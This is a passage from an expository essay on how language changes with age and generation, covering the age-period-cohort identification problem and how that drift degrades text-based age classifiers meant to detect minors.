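Other researchers have interpreted the case differently. DCHP-2's *zed* (2013), an entry in the second edition of the *Dictionary of Canadianisms on Historical Principles*, accepts that children change to "zed" once they are in school, but describes "zee" as a stable minority form, used by about 20% of Canadians across all ages. Boberg and colleagues see "a steady rise of zee" in their 2023–24 survey, in which 10% of people aged 55 and over and 31% of people under 30 chose "zee". Only 39% of the under-30s chose "zed",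 and 30% said that either was fine.

The steady rise is an inference from apparent time, a kind of inference Chambers warned against. The 12-year-olds he studied in 1979 were about 57 when the new survey ran, so they belonged to its oldest group, where only 10% said "zee", as he had predicted. The 31% among the under-30s is also lower than the 39% he reported for people in their early twenties in 1991. The comparison is rough, because his figures come from southern Ontario and the new ones from the whole country, and because the new survey offered "either way" as an answer. If half the people who gave that answer usually say "zee", the figure for the under-30s rises to 46%.

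Chambers's reading still fits the numbers better, at least for Ontario. In the studies that Baxter and Croft collected, Montréal adults changed very little in their use of "zee". If today's under-30s still say "zee" in the 2040s, Boberg and colleagues will have been right.

### What counts as age-grading

Linguists disagree about what "age-grading" covers. In Labov's scheme, it means that individuals change while the community stays the same. Chambers adds that the change must recur at a particular age in successive generations, like a stage of development, and says researchers have reported very few such changes. Wagner and Sankoff use the term for the Montréal future, although their speakers changed at many ages and the community has been moving in the opposite direction for 150 years. Sankoff and Wagner also describe a restudy in Panama as finding both age-grading and community change,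 which is impossible under the definition in the table.

The argument is partly about terminology, but it also reflects a lack of evidence. Following people for decades is slow and expensive, so nobody knows very well how much adults can change, or at what ages.

When a marker is described as age-graded, it therefore helps to check what the researchers observed. They may have found that each new group of teenagers uses the marker and then stops, in which case next year's teenagers will probably use it too. Or they may have found only that some adults changed, which is weak evidence about next year's teenagers. The period studied also matters, because the Montréal future looks like age-grading over 13 years and like a slow decline over 150.

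### Fifty years of Canadian English

The 2023–24 survey repeated many questions from a Canadian survey published in 1972, so it can also test apparent time over half a century. The original collected 14,228 responses from Grade 9 students, most of them 14 years old, and their parents. Those students are now about 65, which puts them in the new survey's oldest group, people aged 55 and over. The comparison is loose because that age range is wide and the two surveys questioned different people. But if today's oldest group gives very different answers from the students of 1972, many people have probably changed since they were 14.

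Three of the questions gave these results:

| Form | Parents, 1972 | Students, 1972 | 55 and over, 2024 | Under 30, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Progress" (noun) with the o of "go" | 59% | 44% | 41% | 12% |
| "Chesterfield" for a sofa | 82% | 68% | 15% | 5% |
| The spelling "colour" | evenly split with "color" | evenly split with "color" | over 80% | over 80% |

The pronunciation of "progress" is a clear example of generational change. The students of 1972 seem to have kept their pronunciation for fifty years, while later generations say the word differently.

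The use of "chesterfield" changed quite differently. Most of the 1972 students used the word, but people their age have since almost entirely given it up, switching as adults mostly to "couch". Young people were somewhat ahead at both dates, but the change was mainly communal.

"Colour" comes closest to pure communal change, since the age groups used it at similar rates in 1972 and again in 2024, when the rates were much higher. A survey at either date alone would have shown no sign of change. Boberg and colleagues suggest that schools adopted British spellings in the late twentieth century. This explains young people's spelling well, but the students of 1972 had left school by the late 1970s, so many of them must have changed their spelling later, perhaps through work or reading.

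"Eavestroughs", the Canadian word for gutters, may also be a case of age-grading, though the survey's summary treats it as decline. The word was chosen by 75% of the oldest group, 60% of the middle group and 34% of the youngest, which in apparent time means it is declining. But in 1972 only 49% of students chose it, against 73% of their parents, and the students' generation now uses it as much as the parents did. Perhaps Canadians learn the word when they first have a house to maintain. Another 23% of the students accepted both words, so part of the rise may be people settling on one. Some decline is still likely, because the under-30s use the word much less than the 1972 students did, even though most of them are older than those students, who were about 14.

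Boberg, Henderson and Mundie (2026), in *A New Survey of Canadian English*, compare the two surveys as a whole and find that American forms have grown at the expense of British and Canadian ones, though generally not in spelling. Boberg and Henderson, in *Current changes underway in Canadian English*, use only the new survey, read in apparent time, and find that change has slowed somewhat among the under-30s. That may be so, but people in their twenties may still change their answers, as "eavestroughs" suggests.

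Adults seem to change their words more readily than their pronunciation. An earlier comparison of Montréal English, which Baxter and Croft include in their collection, found that adults had barely changed how they pronounced "schedule", "progress" and "lever", but had shifted by more than 10 points towards dropping "chesterfield" and towards saying "dove" instead of "dived". This is awkward for anyone working with text, which mainly records words, because most of the evidence that speech settles after adolescence comes from pronunciation.

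### Why teenagers use new forms most

Studies that include children find that use of a new form typically peaks at about 15 to 17 and is lower both among 11- to 14-year-olds and among people in their twenties. Linguists call this the adolescent peak. If each birth cohort were simply ahead of the one before, small children would lead every change instead. The exact age of the peak varies. In a study of a sound change in Panamanian Spanish, young adults were ahead of adolescents both in 1969 and in new recordings from 1982 to 1984.

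The usual explanation is that children first learn to talk from caregivers, who are a generation behind, and only later from older children. Baxter and Croft tested this explanation in a simulation of 1,000 speakers. Each speaker uses the new form at some rate between 0% and 100%. After every conversation, the rate shifts a little towards what the speaker has just heard and said. Everyone slightly favours the new form, which makes it spread, and newborn speakers replace those who die.

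The size of the shift depends on a quantity called λ (lambda), which falls with age. In one version it falls exponentially, where a is the speaker's age:

λ ∝ e^(−0.4a)

By this formula, a twenty-year-old adjusts about one fifty-fifth as much as a ten-year-old after the same conversation. If λ is instead proportional to 1/a², a gentler version, the twenty-year-old adjusts a quarter as much. Under the first formula, each cohort climbs quickly until about age 20 and then stays almost level. Under the second, adults keep moving slowly and gain another 10 to 15 percentage points while the change is at its fastest.

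This is enough to explain why teenagers use new forms the most. Children are still increasing their use, and adults have settled at the lower rates that were normal when they were young. People in their late teens have nearly finished increasing their use, and have done so more recently than adults. Baxter and Croft found that this teenage peak appeared under many patterns of contact between speakers, so it doesn't depend on children learning from their caregivers first.

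A peak in teenagers' use of a new word is easy to mistake for age-grading. Suppose 60% of seventeen-year-olds and 40% of twenty-five-year-olds use the word. If only 35% of the twenty-five-year-olds used it when they were seventeen, more of them have taken it up since, even though comparing the two groups makes it look as though people give the word up in their twenties.

### Slang, spelling and "like"

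The amount of slang people use is probably age-graded, but the particular words may follow a different pattern. Teenagers use more slang and swear more than adults, and they cut back as they grow up, which linguists often attribute to the demand for standard language at work. Each generation of teenagers also has the same reasons to use slang, such as sounding like their friends and unlike their parents. But the words can't easily stay the same, because a word that parents use no longer sets their children apart.

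Suppose that slang use is perfectly age-graded, so that fifteen-year-olds always use 20 slang words in every 1,000 and thirty-five-year-olds always use 5. Suppose too that each cohort picks its own slang words and keeps them. In 2026, fifteen-year-olds would use almost none of the teenage slang of 2006, while thirty-five-year-olds, who were fifteen in 2006, would use 5 of those words in every 1,000. A list of teenage slang made in 2006 would now pick out thirty-five-year-olds instead of fifteen-year-olds, even though teenagers used as much slang as before.

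People who grew up with a slang word may abandon it along with everyone else, as Canadians did with "chesterfield", a word for a sofa. A word may also spread to all ages, as "cool" did, and no longer indicate a person's age. The Canadian surveys covered words for things such as sofas and gutters rather than slang, but their results make it doubtful that adults simply keep the vocabulary they had at 15.

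Laughter in teenagers' instant messages is a common example of age-grading in online language. In one collection, the youngest teenagers wrote "lol" the most and older ones wrote it less, while "haha" became more common with age. One explanation is that older teenagers notice that "lol" is typical of younger ones and deliberately use it less. That may be right, but the same difference between ages could also arise if each cohort started out using "lol" more than the last. Plenty of people in their forties also write "lol", so teenage slang doesn't always disappear within a few years.

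Spelling probably divides in a similar way. "Colour" is a standard spelling that schools teach and editors enforce, and Canadians of all ages moved towards it together. Stretching "nice" into "niiiice" is a choice of tone. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation for why older users' tweets are similar would suggest that adults avoid such stretching because they have to write properly at work. If so, each new generation of teenagers will do it and then grow out of it. But a person who writes formal reports at work can still write "niiiice" to a friend, and we would need messages from the same people over many years to know how often they do.

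"Like" is harder to classify because it has several uses. Many people who said "she was like, no way" as teenagers in the 1990s still say it as parents, which suggests generational change. But they may say it less often than they did at 15, in which case the word would be generational and its frequency partly age-graded.

The new Canadian survey covers a different use, in sentences such as "it looks like he'll go". From the oldest group to the youngest, the share who preferred "like" rose from 44% to 74%, while the share who preferred "as if" fell from 20% to 6%. Boberg and colleagues remark that "it looks as if it's going to rain" now sounds formal. In Montréal, people took up the formal-sounding form as they got older, so some Canadians who say "like" today may say "as if" when they are sixty.

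## Separating age, birth year and calendar year in data

A service that keeps dated messages from users of known age could look for Labov's patterns by running its own trend and panel studies. But no amount of data can fully separate the patterns, because birth year equals calendar year minus age. Everyone who turns 15 in 2026 was born in 2011, so no two groups can differ in birth year alone.

Statisticians call this the age–period–cohort identification problem. "Period" means the calendar year, and "cohort" means the birth cohort.

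### The algebra

Let p be the chance that a person uses a certain marker. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A simple model adds up three straight-line trends:

log-odds = αa + βt + γ(t − a)

Here a is age, t is the calendar year and t − a is the birth year. The full model also includes a constant, which does not affect the argument. Only α is nonzero in pure age-grading, only β in pure communal change, and only γ in pure generational change.

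For any number k, replacing α, β and γ with α + k, β − k and γ + k adds k(a − t + t − a) to the log-odds, which is zero. Every prediction stays the same for every person in every year, so no data can favour one set of values over the other. As Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, even an infinitely large sample wouldn't help.

Suppose that in 2026 the log-odds of using some word fall by 0.04 with each year of age, and that half of fifteen-year-olds use it. People may be dropping the word as they get older (α = −0.04), or people born each year may use it more than those born the year before (γ = 0.04). Both explanations fit a single year of data equally well. The table shows what each predicts for 2036, along with a mixed explanation in which getting older lowers use but each calendar year raises it for everyone (α = −0.04, β = 0.04).

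| Explanation | Age 15 in 2026 | Age 25 in 2026 | Age 35 in 2026 | Age 15 in 2036 | Age 25 in 2036 | Age 35 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 50% | 40% | 31% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| Birth year only | 50% | 40% | 31% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Age and calendar year | 50% | 40% | 31% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Data from 2036 would separate "age only" from "birth year only" only if we assume that the calendar year has no effect of its own. Without that assumption, a rise to 60% fits the mixed explanation just as well as "birth year only". Usage staying at 50% wouldn't prove age-grading either, because each birth year might still have higher usage than the last while everyone's use declined by the same amount (γ = 0.04, β = −0.04).

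Following the same people over time doesn't separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year. In the table, half of the fifteen-year-olds of 2026 use the word, and half of them still use it at 25. Age and calendar year may have had no effect, or growing older may have lowered their use while changes over the decade raised it by the same amount. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain that a survey in one year measures α − γ and a panel measures α + β. Comparing people of the same age in different years gives β + γ. But α + β is the sum of the other two, so there are only two independent measurements for three unknowns.

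This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts while the trends continue, because every version predicts the same future. It matters when a trend stops. Suppose that in 2036, when 60% of fifteen-year-olds use the word, people of all ages stop taking it up. Under the mixed explanation, the share of that group using the word will fall to 50% by the time they are 25. If only birth year matters, there was no such trend to stop, and the share will stay at 60%. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of youth would flag more of these adults in the second case.

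### What the data can settle

The problem affects only straight-line trends. As *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains, researchers can estimate departures from a straight line without extra assumptions. If a word's use jumps at every age in 2020 and then levels off, the jump is an effect of calendar year. A sharp bend at age 17 in every collection year is an effect of age. If the bend instead moves from age 17 to age 20 over three years, it is an effect of birth year.

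Even a clear bend doesn't reveal the slopes on either side of it. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.30 a year up to age 17 and then fall by 0.04 a year. Adding k = 0.04 to both slopes gives a rise of 0.34 a year followed by a flat line. The slope changes by 0.34 at age 17 in both versions, but people give the word up after 17 in the first and keep it in the second. The data therefore can't show whether adults drop the word, which is what a service needs to know.

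Assumptions can narrow the range of answers without picking a single one. In the table's 2036 data for "birth year only", α + β is 0 and β + γ is 0.04. If researchers assume that the calendar-year trend lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the age trend must lie in the same range and the birth-year trend between 0.03 and 0.05, so the change is mostly generational. If they assume only that people don't take the word up as they age and that later cohorts don't use it less, the birth-year trend could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04. Fosse and Winship recommend stating such bounds openly and basing them on knowledge from outside the data.

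### What the usual fixes assume

Most methods that give a single answer rest on a stronger assumption, which users may not notice.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Leave out age, calendar year or birth year | The omitted variable has no effect, neither a trend nor a bend |
| Equality constraint | Two neighbouring groups, such as 13- and 14-year-olds, are exactly alike |
| Intrinsic estimator | Of all the answers that fit equally well, the one closest to zero is right |
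| Hierarchical model | In practice, birth year has almost no overall trend |
| Proxy variable | One measured cause, such as having a job, accounts for the whole effect of age |

Leaving out age, birth year or calendar year is the most common choice, according to Fosse and Winship. This choice is partly testable, because researchers can check the data for nonlinear effects of the omitted variable.

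A small error in the equality constraint, which the sociologist Willard Rodgers called "exquisitely precise", can produce a large error in the age trend. If the log-odds for 13- and 14-year-olds really differ by 0.05, treating the two ages as identical makes the trend wrong by 0.05 a year. Over thirty years the error reaches 1.5, enough to change a probability of 50% to 18%.

The intrinsic estimator's results depend partly on how many groups the data contain. It also favors the smallest effects that fit the data, and there is no reason to expect a word's history to match them. Ridge regression, the method behind Sap and colleagues' word list, gives similar results because it also favors small effects. A developer who entered age, year and birth year into it would get three estimates and no warning that the data cannot separate them. The hierarchical model is a particularly bad choice for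 slang because its assumptions tend to rule out generational change in advance.

*Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) also lists a rule that each set of effects must add up to zero. That rule only sets the level from which the effects are measured, so the slopes for age, birth year and calendar year still cannot be separated.

Some researchers reject the three-part model's assumption that age, period and cohort have independent effects that add up. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) instead treats a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, meaning that the same events affect people differently at different ages. This suits slang well. If a video makes a word popular in 2026 and only people aged 12 to 16 take it up, their birth years stand out because of how old they were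 when the video appeared. Similarly, in Baxter and Croft's simulation, all speakers hear the new form but the young adjust more.

### Forty years of speech in Philadelphia

Josef Fruehwald's 2017 study, *Generations, lifespans, and the zeitgeist*, used interviews that students on a graduate course had recorded in Philadelphia between 1973 and 2012. The 325 speakers, all white and largely working class, were born between 1889 and 1998. Nobody was interviewed twice, but people born in the same year were recorded at different ages. For example, one woman born in 1940 might have been interviewed at 35 and another at 55.

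Earlier researchers had split the recordings by hand. Zellou and Tamminga compared speakers under 25 from different decades to look for generational change, and speakers born in the 1940s at different ages to look for change over a lifetime. This discards most of the data, so Fruehwald instead fitted a smooth surface over birth date and interview year:

outcome = f(birth date, interview year) + speaker + word

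The function f can bend in any direction, so a change need not follow a straight line. The other terms allow for individual speakers and words that differ from the average. He fitted the model separately for men and women, then followed each birth year across the surface. A flat line means people born that year sounded the same whenever they were interviewed.

| Change | Main pattern | Exceptions |
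|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "right" and "nice" | Generational | Scattered shifts among men, with no consistent trend |
| Vowel in "out" and "down" | Generational, later reversing | None |
| "Um" replacing "uh" | Generational | None |
| Vowel in "make" and "same" | Generational | Women born after about 1950 moved further as they aged |
| Vowel in "over" and "most" | Generational | Men, mainly middle-aged or older, moved backwards in the 1980s |

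Fruehwald calls the men's shift in the 1980s a zeitgeist effect, one tied to the time of the interview. The evidence for this is strong because the shift departs from a straight line. Age alone can't explain it, because men who were 60 in the 1980s were changing their vowel and men who were 60 in the 1990s were not.

The flat lines show only that α + β is about zero. Either adults' speech was stable, or ageing and calendar year had equal and opposite effects. Stability is a much simpler explanation, because opposing effects would have had to cancel out for decades, in both sexes and for changes as different as a vowel and a filler word. The women's vowel in "make" is harder to interpret. Fruehwald describes a change over the lifespan, but a trend among younger women in those years would produce the same lines.

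The method has two limits that matter for age classifiers. It detects only changes that many people make in the same direction, so opposite changes in individuals cancel out. The recordings also included few adolescents, so Fruehwald restricted the results to ages 20 to 90, which leaves out the years around 18.

### Word meanings in Congress

*Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* (Kamath, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern in word meanings. The study analysed 7.9 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. It used a language model to sort uses of words such as "articles" into senses, and tracked 163 senses that had become more or less common.

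Their model's age effect is 0 if usage depends only on the calendar year and 1 if it depends only on birth year. The average was 0.13, which means that 60-year-olds used a word roughly as 40-year-olds had used it two or three years earlier. Individual politicians changed too. Of the six who used "outstanding" most often, the majority became less likely to use it to mean "still remaining".

To get a single answer, Kamath and colleagues assumed that age by itself causes no change, which sets α to zero. A more flexible model fitted the speeches almost equally well, but this can't test the assumption, because moving a trend between age and calendar year leaves the fit unchanged. A better reason to accept it is that the senses rose and fell at different times, and the geopolitical sense of "satellite" both rose and fell. For ageing to explain this, it would have to push people towards whichever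 sense was gaining at the time.

This fits the Canadian surveys, in which adults abandoned "chesterfield" but kept their pronunciation of "progress". It is also a reason not to assume that slang will follow the same pattern as Philadelphia's vowels. But the youngest speaker was 25, and politicians seldom use slang in Congress. Morgan Sonderegger, one of the researchers, said in McGill University's announcement that predicting how people take up teenagers' slang would require further study.

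### A generational break among bloggers

Rosenthal and McKeown (2011), in *Age Prediction in Blogs*, used classifiers to look for a break in writing style between generations. They suspected that people who were at university when social media appeared write differently from people born earlier. In 2010 they downloaded about 24,500 LiveJournal blogs by Americans, with up to 25 recent posts from each.

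For each birth year from 1975 to 1988, Rosenthal and McKeown trained a classifier to separate 1,500 bloggers born before that year from 1,500 born in or after it. If writing changed abruptly between two birth years, a split there should work unusually well. Accuracy generally rose with later splits, and the splits at 1977, 1979, 1982, 1983 and 1984 each did significantly better than all earlier ones. The best classifiers reached 80% accuracy for 1979 and 82% for 1984, compared with 50% for guessing. Rosenthal and McKeown linked these years to technologies such as instant messaging, text messages and Facebook, which arrived when people born then were of university age.

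The data can't separate birth year from age. In 2010, people born in 1984 turned 26, so "born before or after 1984" and "older or younger than 26" describe the same two groups. Replacing every birth year in the experiment with an age would not change what the classifiers learned or how they scored. The break between the groups could come from growing up with Facebook, or from getting jobs, marrying and taking on mortgages in one's late twenties. The words that distinguished the age groups included "school" for the youngest and "house" for the oldest, which suggests that life stage played a part.

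The link to technology is also imprecise. People born between 1977 and 1984 were aged 18 to 22 at some point between 1995 and 2006, so any technology that took off in those twelve years would match at least one of these birth years.

Rosenthal and McKeown chose birth year because, unlike age, it never changes. That makes it a sensible label for people, but using it doesn't show that a difference between age groups is generational. For example, they report finding no significant break at age 18, which corresponded to "bloggers born in 1986" in an earlier study's data, but those bloggers were about 24 by 2010.

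The posts went back as far as 2000, so some bloggers' writing covered several ages, but the classifiers combined each person's posts. Rosenthal and McKeown also repeated an experiment that Schler and colleagues had run on blogs from 2004. This added a second date, but the older blogs came from another site, and Sap and colleagues' results show how much a change of site can matter. A second download from LiveJournal in 2015 would have been more useful. A generational break would still have been at birth year 1984, by then age 31, while a break caused by life stage would have stayed at age 26 and moved to people born in 1989.

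### What a labelled corpus needs

A dataset for this work needs the date of each message and each writer's date of birth. An age in whole years isn't enough, because someone who is 17 in 2026 could have been born in 2008 or 2009, an age saved on an account is wrong after the next birthday, and a few months determine which rules apply near the cut-off.

The messages must also come from several years, with the same birth cohorts appearing at different ages. A small version could sample four ages every three years. Each cell shows the approximate birth year:

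| Age | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 |
| 17 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 |
| 20 | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 23 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |

Each column shows different ages in one year, and each row shows the same age in different years. People born in 2009 appear along a diagonal, at ages 17, 20 and 23. Researchers need at least three collection years to see whether a trend bends, because two can show only a straight line.

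The gaps between ages should also match the gaps between collections, as they do here. When they don't, even the bends can become hard to identify, a problem that *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) addresses. Fosse and Winship warn that unequal intervals can create false cycles. A company that samples every year but stores ages in five-year bands would have this problem.

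Each sample should include some people from earlier samples. Suppose the 2009 birth cohort writes more formally at 20 than it did at 17. Individuals may have changed how they write, or those who went to university may have stayed on the service while others left. Following individuals separates these explanations, but those who stay may differ from those who leave, so each sample also needs new people.

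The text should come from a source that changes as little as possible, or at least one whose changes are recorded. If a chatbot launches a homework mode in 2029, teenagers may write about algebra far more often even though they haven't changed themselves. In the model, this would look like a calendar-year effect confined to young people. It would also help to record people's circumstances, such as whether they have a job. Starting work, rather than age itself, may make people drop slang, and researchers could test this by comparing 19-year-olds who have jobs with those who don't.

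A company with archived messages and reliable birth dates could start with the data it already has. It could also check predictions made from earlier years' messages against messages from later years.

### Why slang may disappear first

A service must wait three years to learn whether 17-year-olds still use a word at 20, and eight years to learn whether they use it at 25. These comparisons measure α + β, which is enough to tell whether the classifier still labels former teenagers as teenagers, even if the cause remains unclear.

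Large samples can shorten the wait for some answers. Suppose use of the word that half of fifteen-year-olds use rises at that age by 0.04 in log-odds each year. After three years, 53% will use it, and a study would need about 4,400 fifteen-year-olds at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. After ten years, 60% will use it, and the study would need only about 400 at each date. A large service could easily find 4,400 fifteen-year-olds, but it would still have to wait eight years to see how today's seventeen-year-olds write at 25.

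The textbook chapter *Slang* cites Allan and Burridge (2006) for an estimate that only about 10% of the slang terms that emerge over a fifteen-year period survive. If this means that 10% are left after fifteen years, and the same share of the remaining terms disappears each year, about 63% survive for three years and 29% for eight. Most terms would then be gone before anyone knew whether their users had kept them into adulthood. These are rough numbers from a second-hand estimate, and new terms may disappear even faster at first.

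The best long-running collections of slang don't show whether people keep using the same slang as they age. Eble's *Slang and Sociability* draws on more than 10,000 examples that her students at the University of North Carolina submitted over about twenty years. Such a collection can show how long a word lasts among students, but not whether graduates still use it. Tom Dalzell, an editor of slang dictionaries, writes in an essay for PBS's *words that shouldn't be?* that adults keep a core slang vocabulary from their youth. That is plausible, but testing it would require following students after they graduate.

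Researchers could instead study many old slang words in archived messages and see what usually happened to them. They would have to include the words that failed. "Cool" has been around since the 1950s, long enough to study in detail, but its history is a poor guide to slang that teenagers abandon within a year.

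## What language change does to a trained age classifier

A company has to train an age classifier on the messages it has, without waiting years to see how the use of a word changes. Language keeps changing once the classifier is in use, so the classifier eventually becomes outdated. It may then miss more minors, flag more adults as minors, or perform much as before, depending on what has changed in the language.

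### Four probabilities

Let x be the text someone writes and y their age class, here minor or adult. The probability of finding a certain text and a certain age class together can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x|y) × p(y)

p(x, y) = p(y|x) × p(x)

Here p(y) is the share of users in an age class, p(x) is how common the text is among all users, and p(x|y) is how often users in that class write it. The classifier has to estimate p(y|x), the chance that whoever wrote the text belongs to the class.

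*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) names the kinds of shift by which probability distributions change. Here, x is the text and y is the writer's age group. In prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. This happens if thousands of fifteen-year-olds start using a chatbot in September and write as earlier fifteen-year-olds did. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. During a World Cup, more users ask about football, but minors may still make up the same share of those who ask. In concept shift, the relation between text and age changes.

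Researchers have probably studied covariate shift the most. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the natural assumption where x causes y. With age, the cause runs the other way. Being fifteen affects how a person writes, but writing "bruh" doesn't make anyone fifteen. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) treats problems like this, in which the class determines the features, as a type of their own. Language change therefore acts on p(x|y), the way people of a given age write. Its effect on the classifier's task follows from Bayes' rule:

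p(minor|x) / p(adult|x) = [p(x|minor) / p(x|adult)] × [p(minor) / p(adult)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the text points to a minor. Language change alters this bracket, and a change in who uses the service alters the second. A classifier trained in 2026 has the 2026 values of both built into it.

### One marker over ten years

Suppose that in 2026, 40% of 15-year-olds and 20% of 25-year-olds use a certain word, and that a service has equally many users of each age. Someone who uses the word is then twice as likely to be 15 as 25. Suppose also that the service has a crude classifier that flags everyone who uses the word and nobody else. The table shows how this classifier would perform in 2036, without retraining, under each of Labov's three patterns of change.

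| | 15-year-olds who use it | 25-year-olds who use it | Likelihood ratio | Missed minors | Flagged adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2036, age-grading | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2036, generational change | 5% | 40% | 1 to 8 | 95% | 40% |
| 2036, communal change | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 40% |

Under age-grading, both errors stay the same.

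Under generational change, the 15-year-olds of 2026 keep using the word as adults, while new teenagers don't use it. The classifier mistakes more adults for minors and more minors for adults. The word is now evidence that a writer is an adult, so the service would do better to flag everyone who doesn't use it.

Under communal change, people of all ages take up the word, and it becomes a weaker sign of youth. The share of adults flagged doubles from 20% to 40%, but the share of minors missed falls from 60% to 40%, so a company that looked only at missed minors would think its classifier had improved. If the word instead went out of fashion and its use halved in both age groups, the classifier would miss 80% of minors and flag 10% of adults. The likelihood ratio would still be 2 to 1, so error rates can change even when the ratio doesn't.

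The reversal under generational change comes well before the tenth year. If both percentages change at a constant rate, the two ages use the word equally often after about three years and eight months, and after that the word is a sign that the writer is 25.

Real classifiers combine many markers, so one misleading word seldom decides a case, but several can. In 2036, a 25-year-old's other writing might suggest a 30% chance that she is a minor. If she also uses two words like this one, and they occur independently of each other, the stale classifier doubles the odds for each word and estimates 63%, enough to flag her at a 50% threshold. With the likelihood ratios of 2036, the same two words would lower the estimate to below 1%.

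### A test on five years of tweets

Jaidka and colleagues ran the most direct test of how time affects an age classifier. They used tweets from 554 people in the United States who had stated their age in a survey and agreed to share their posts. All of them spoke English as a primary language and had posted at least ten times in each year from 2011 to 2015, with a median of 156 posts a year.

With so few people, many words would have appeared in only a handful of accounts, so the researchers measured how much of each person's writing fell into each of 2,000 topics. These topics are clusters of words that tend to occur together in Facebook posts, such as "bed", "sleep" and "tired". The researchers trained a separate regression model on each year's posts and tested each model on posts from every year, using people left out of the training.

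The age models were most accurate on posts from the year they were trained on. They tended to overestimate age on later posts and underestimate it on earlier ones. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that language was changing faster than people were ageing. Sap and colleagues' word list, trained on a separate and much larger set of people, was also less accurate on the 2015 tweets than on those from 2011, so the small sample isn't the only reason for the decline.

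The errors differed by birth year. For the youngest people, born between 1992 and 1997, the 2011 model overestimated age by about two years for every year that had passed. For the oldest, it underestimated age. The researchers also compared people of the same age in successive years, such as the 22-year-olds of 2011 and those of 2012. The model's error changed considerably from year to year for 22-year-olds, but hardly at all for people in their late thirties. The researchers took this to mean that people in their late teens and early twenties write differently from those who were the same age a year earlier, while people in their late thirties write much as their predecessors did.

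Finally, they compared the weights in the 2011 and 2015 models. Some of the largest changes were reversals:

| Topic | Weight in 2011 | Weight in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Email (send, message, contact) | +168.5 | −53.7 |
| Accommodation (place, stay, move) | +162.2 | −101.8 |
| Swearing | +38.1 | −46.0 |
| Meetings (conference, council, board) | −44.0 | +38.6 |
| Skills (management, business, research) | −26.4 | +158.0 |
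| Hacking (virus, worm, system) | −99.6 | +253.5 |

Writing about email predicted an older user in the 2011 model and a younger one in the 2015 model. More topics reversed when the researchers compared everyone than when they compared only the 429 people aged 18 to 41 in those years. They infer that part of the drift came from the sample growing older.

These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. A regression weight measures what a topic adds after accounting for the other topics, and with 2,000 topics and 554 people, many different sets of weights fit about equally well. Swearing had a positive weight in 2011 although teenagers generally swear more than adults, so the weights evidently don't just reflect how much each age group uses a topic.

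### Why the old models guessed too high

Jaidka and colleagues suggest that young users of 2011 kept some of their topics while older users took up newer trends. The topics that young users kept can't explain why the model's age estimates for the young were too high, because words and topics that a birth cohort keeps make an outdated classifier's estimates too low. If a woman who was 16 in 2011 still wrote the same way in 2015, the 2011 model would have estimated her age as 16 when she was 20.

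This explanation fits the older users better. If someone still wrote at 45 as he had at 41, the model would have estimated his age as 41, and it did underestimate the ages of people like him.

Something else must have raised the estimates for the young. Changes in their lives could be part of the reason, but they don't seem to be all of it. People born in 1993 were 18 in 2011 and 22 in 2015, and in between many of them found jobs and started to write about meetings, which could easily age their writing by more than four years. But the 22-year-olds of 2011 had also been starting jobs, so if this were the whole explanation, the model would have overestimated their ages just as much. The comparison of same-age users suggests that it didn't, though the comparison is noisy, because 554 people spread over 28 birth years is only about 20 per year.

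Another possibility is that topics spread from older to younger people. If mainly older people wrote about email and accommodation in 2011, and young people had started to by 2015, the old model would have classified young people's posts on these topics as written by older people. The reversed weights are consistent with this, though they may be weak evidence.

Young people may also have started using different words. A word coined after training has no effect on the estimate of a model with a fixed list of words or topics. The invented word list gave the message about the confiscated phone an estimated age of 17.5, which included a two-year reduction for "ugh". If teenagers replace "ugh" with a new word that isn't on the list, the estimate for the same message rises to 19.5, and the service fails to identify a minor. This could happen every time teenage slang changes.

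A pull towards the average would make all of these worse. As a model's evidence for youth becomes less reliable, its estimates for young people rise towards the middle of the range and its estimates for old people fall towards it. This closely matches the pattern by birth year. Taken literally, an overestimate of twice the elapsed time would make a 22-year-old in 2015 look about 30, not far from the sample's average age of 33.5. But a pull towards the average can't be the only cause. The people in the sample were four years older in 2015, so if the model had kept predicting the average age of 2011, its predictions would have been too low overall. They were too high, so the writing as a whole must have become more like what the model associated with older people.

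We can't tell from the data how much each of these contributed. Jaidka and colleagues say that researchers still have to separate changes in language from changes in topics and trends. Their study used topics throughout, so it provides little evidence about spelling or punctuation.

A classifier that overestimates young users' ages will mistake some minors for adults, but the study's sample included few minors. The youngest person was 14 in 2011 and 18 by 2015, so the test of the 2011 model on 2015 posts involved only adults. The changes that made 22-year-olds look older, such as a first job, may not apply to 14-year-olds. The study is good evidence that an age classifier can lose accuracy within four years and that it does so fastest for young users. It is still unknown whether it would overestimate or underestimate the ages of 13-year-olds.

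### How other text classifiers age

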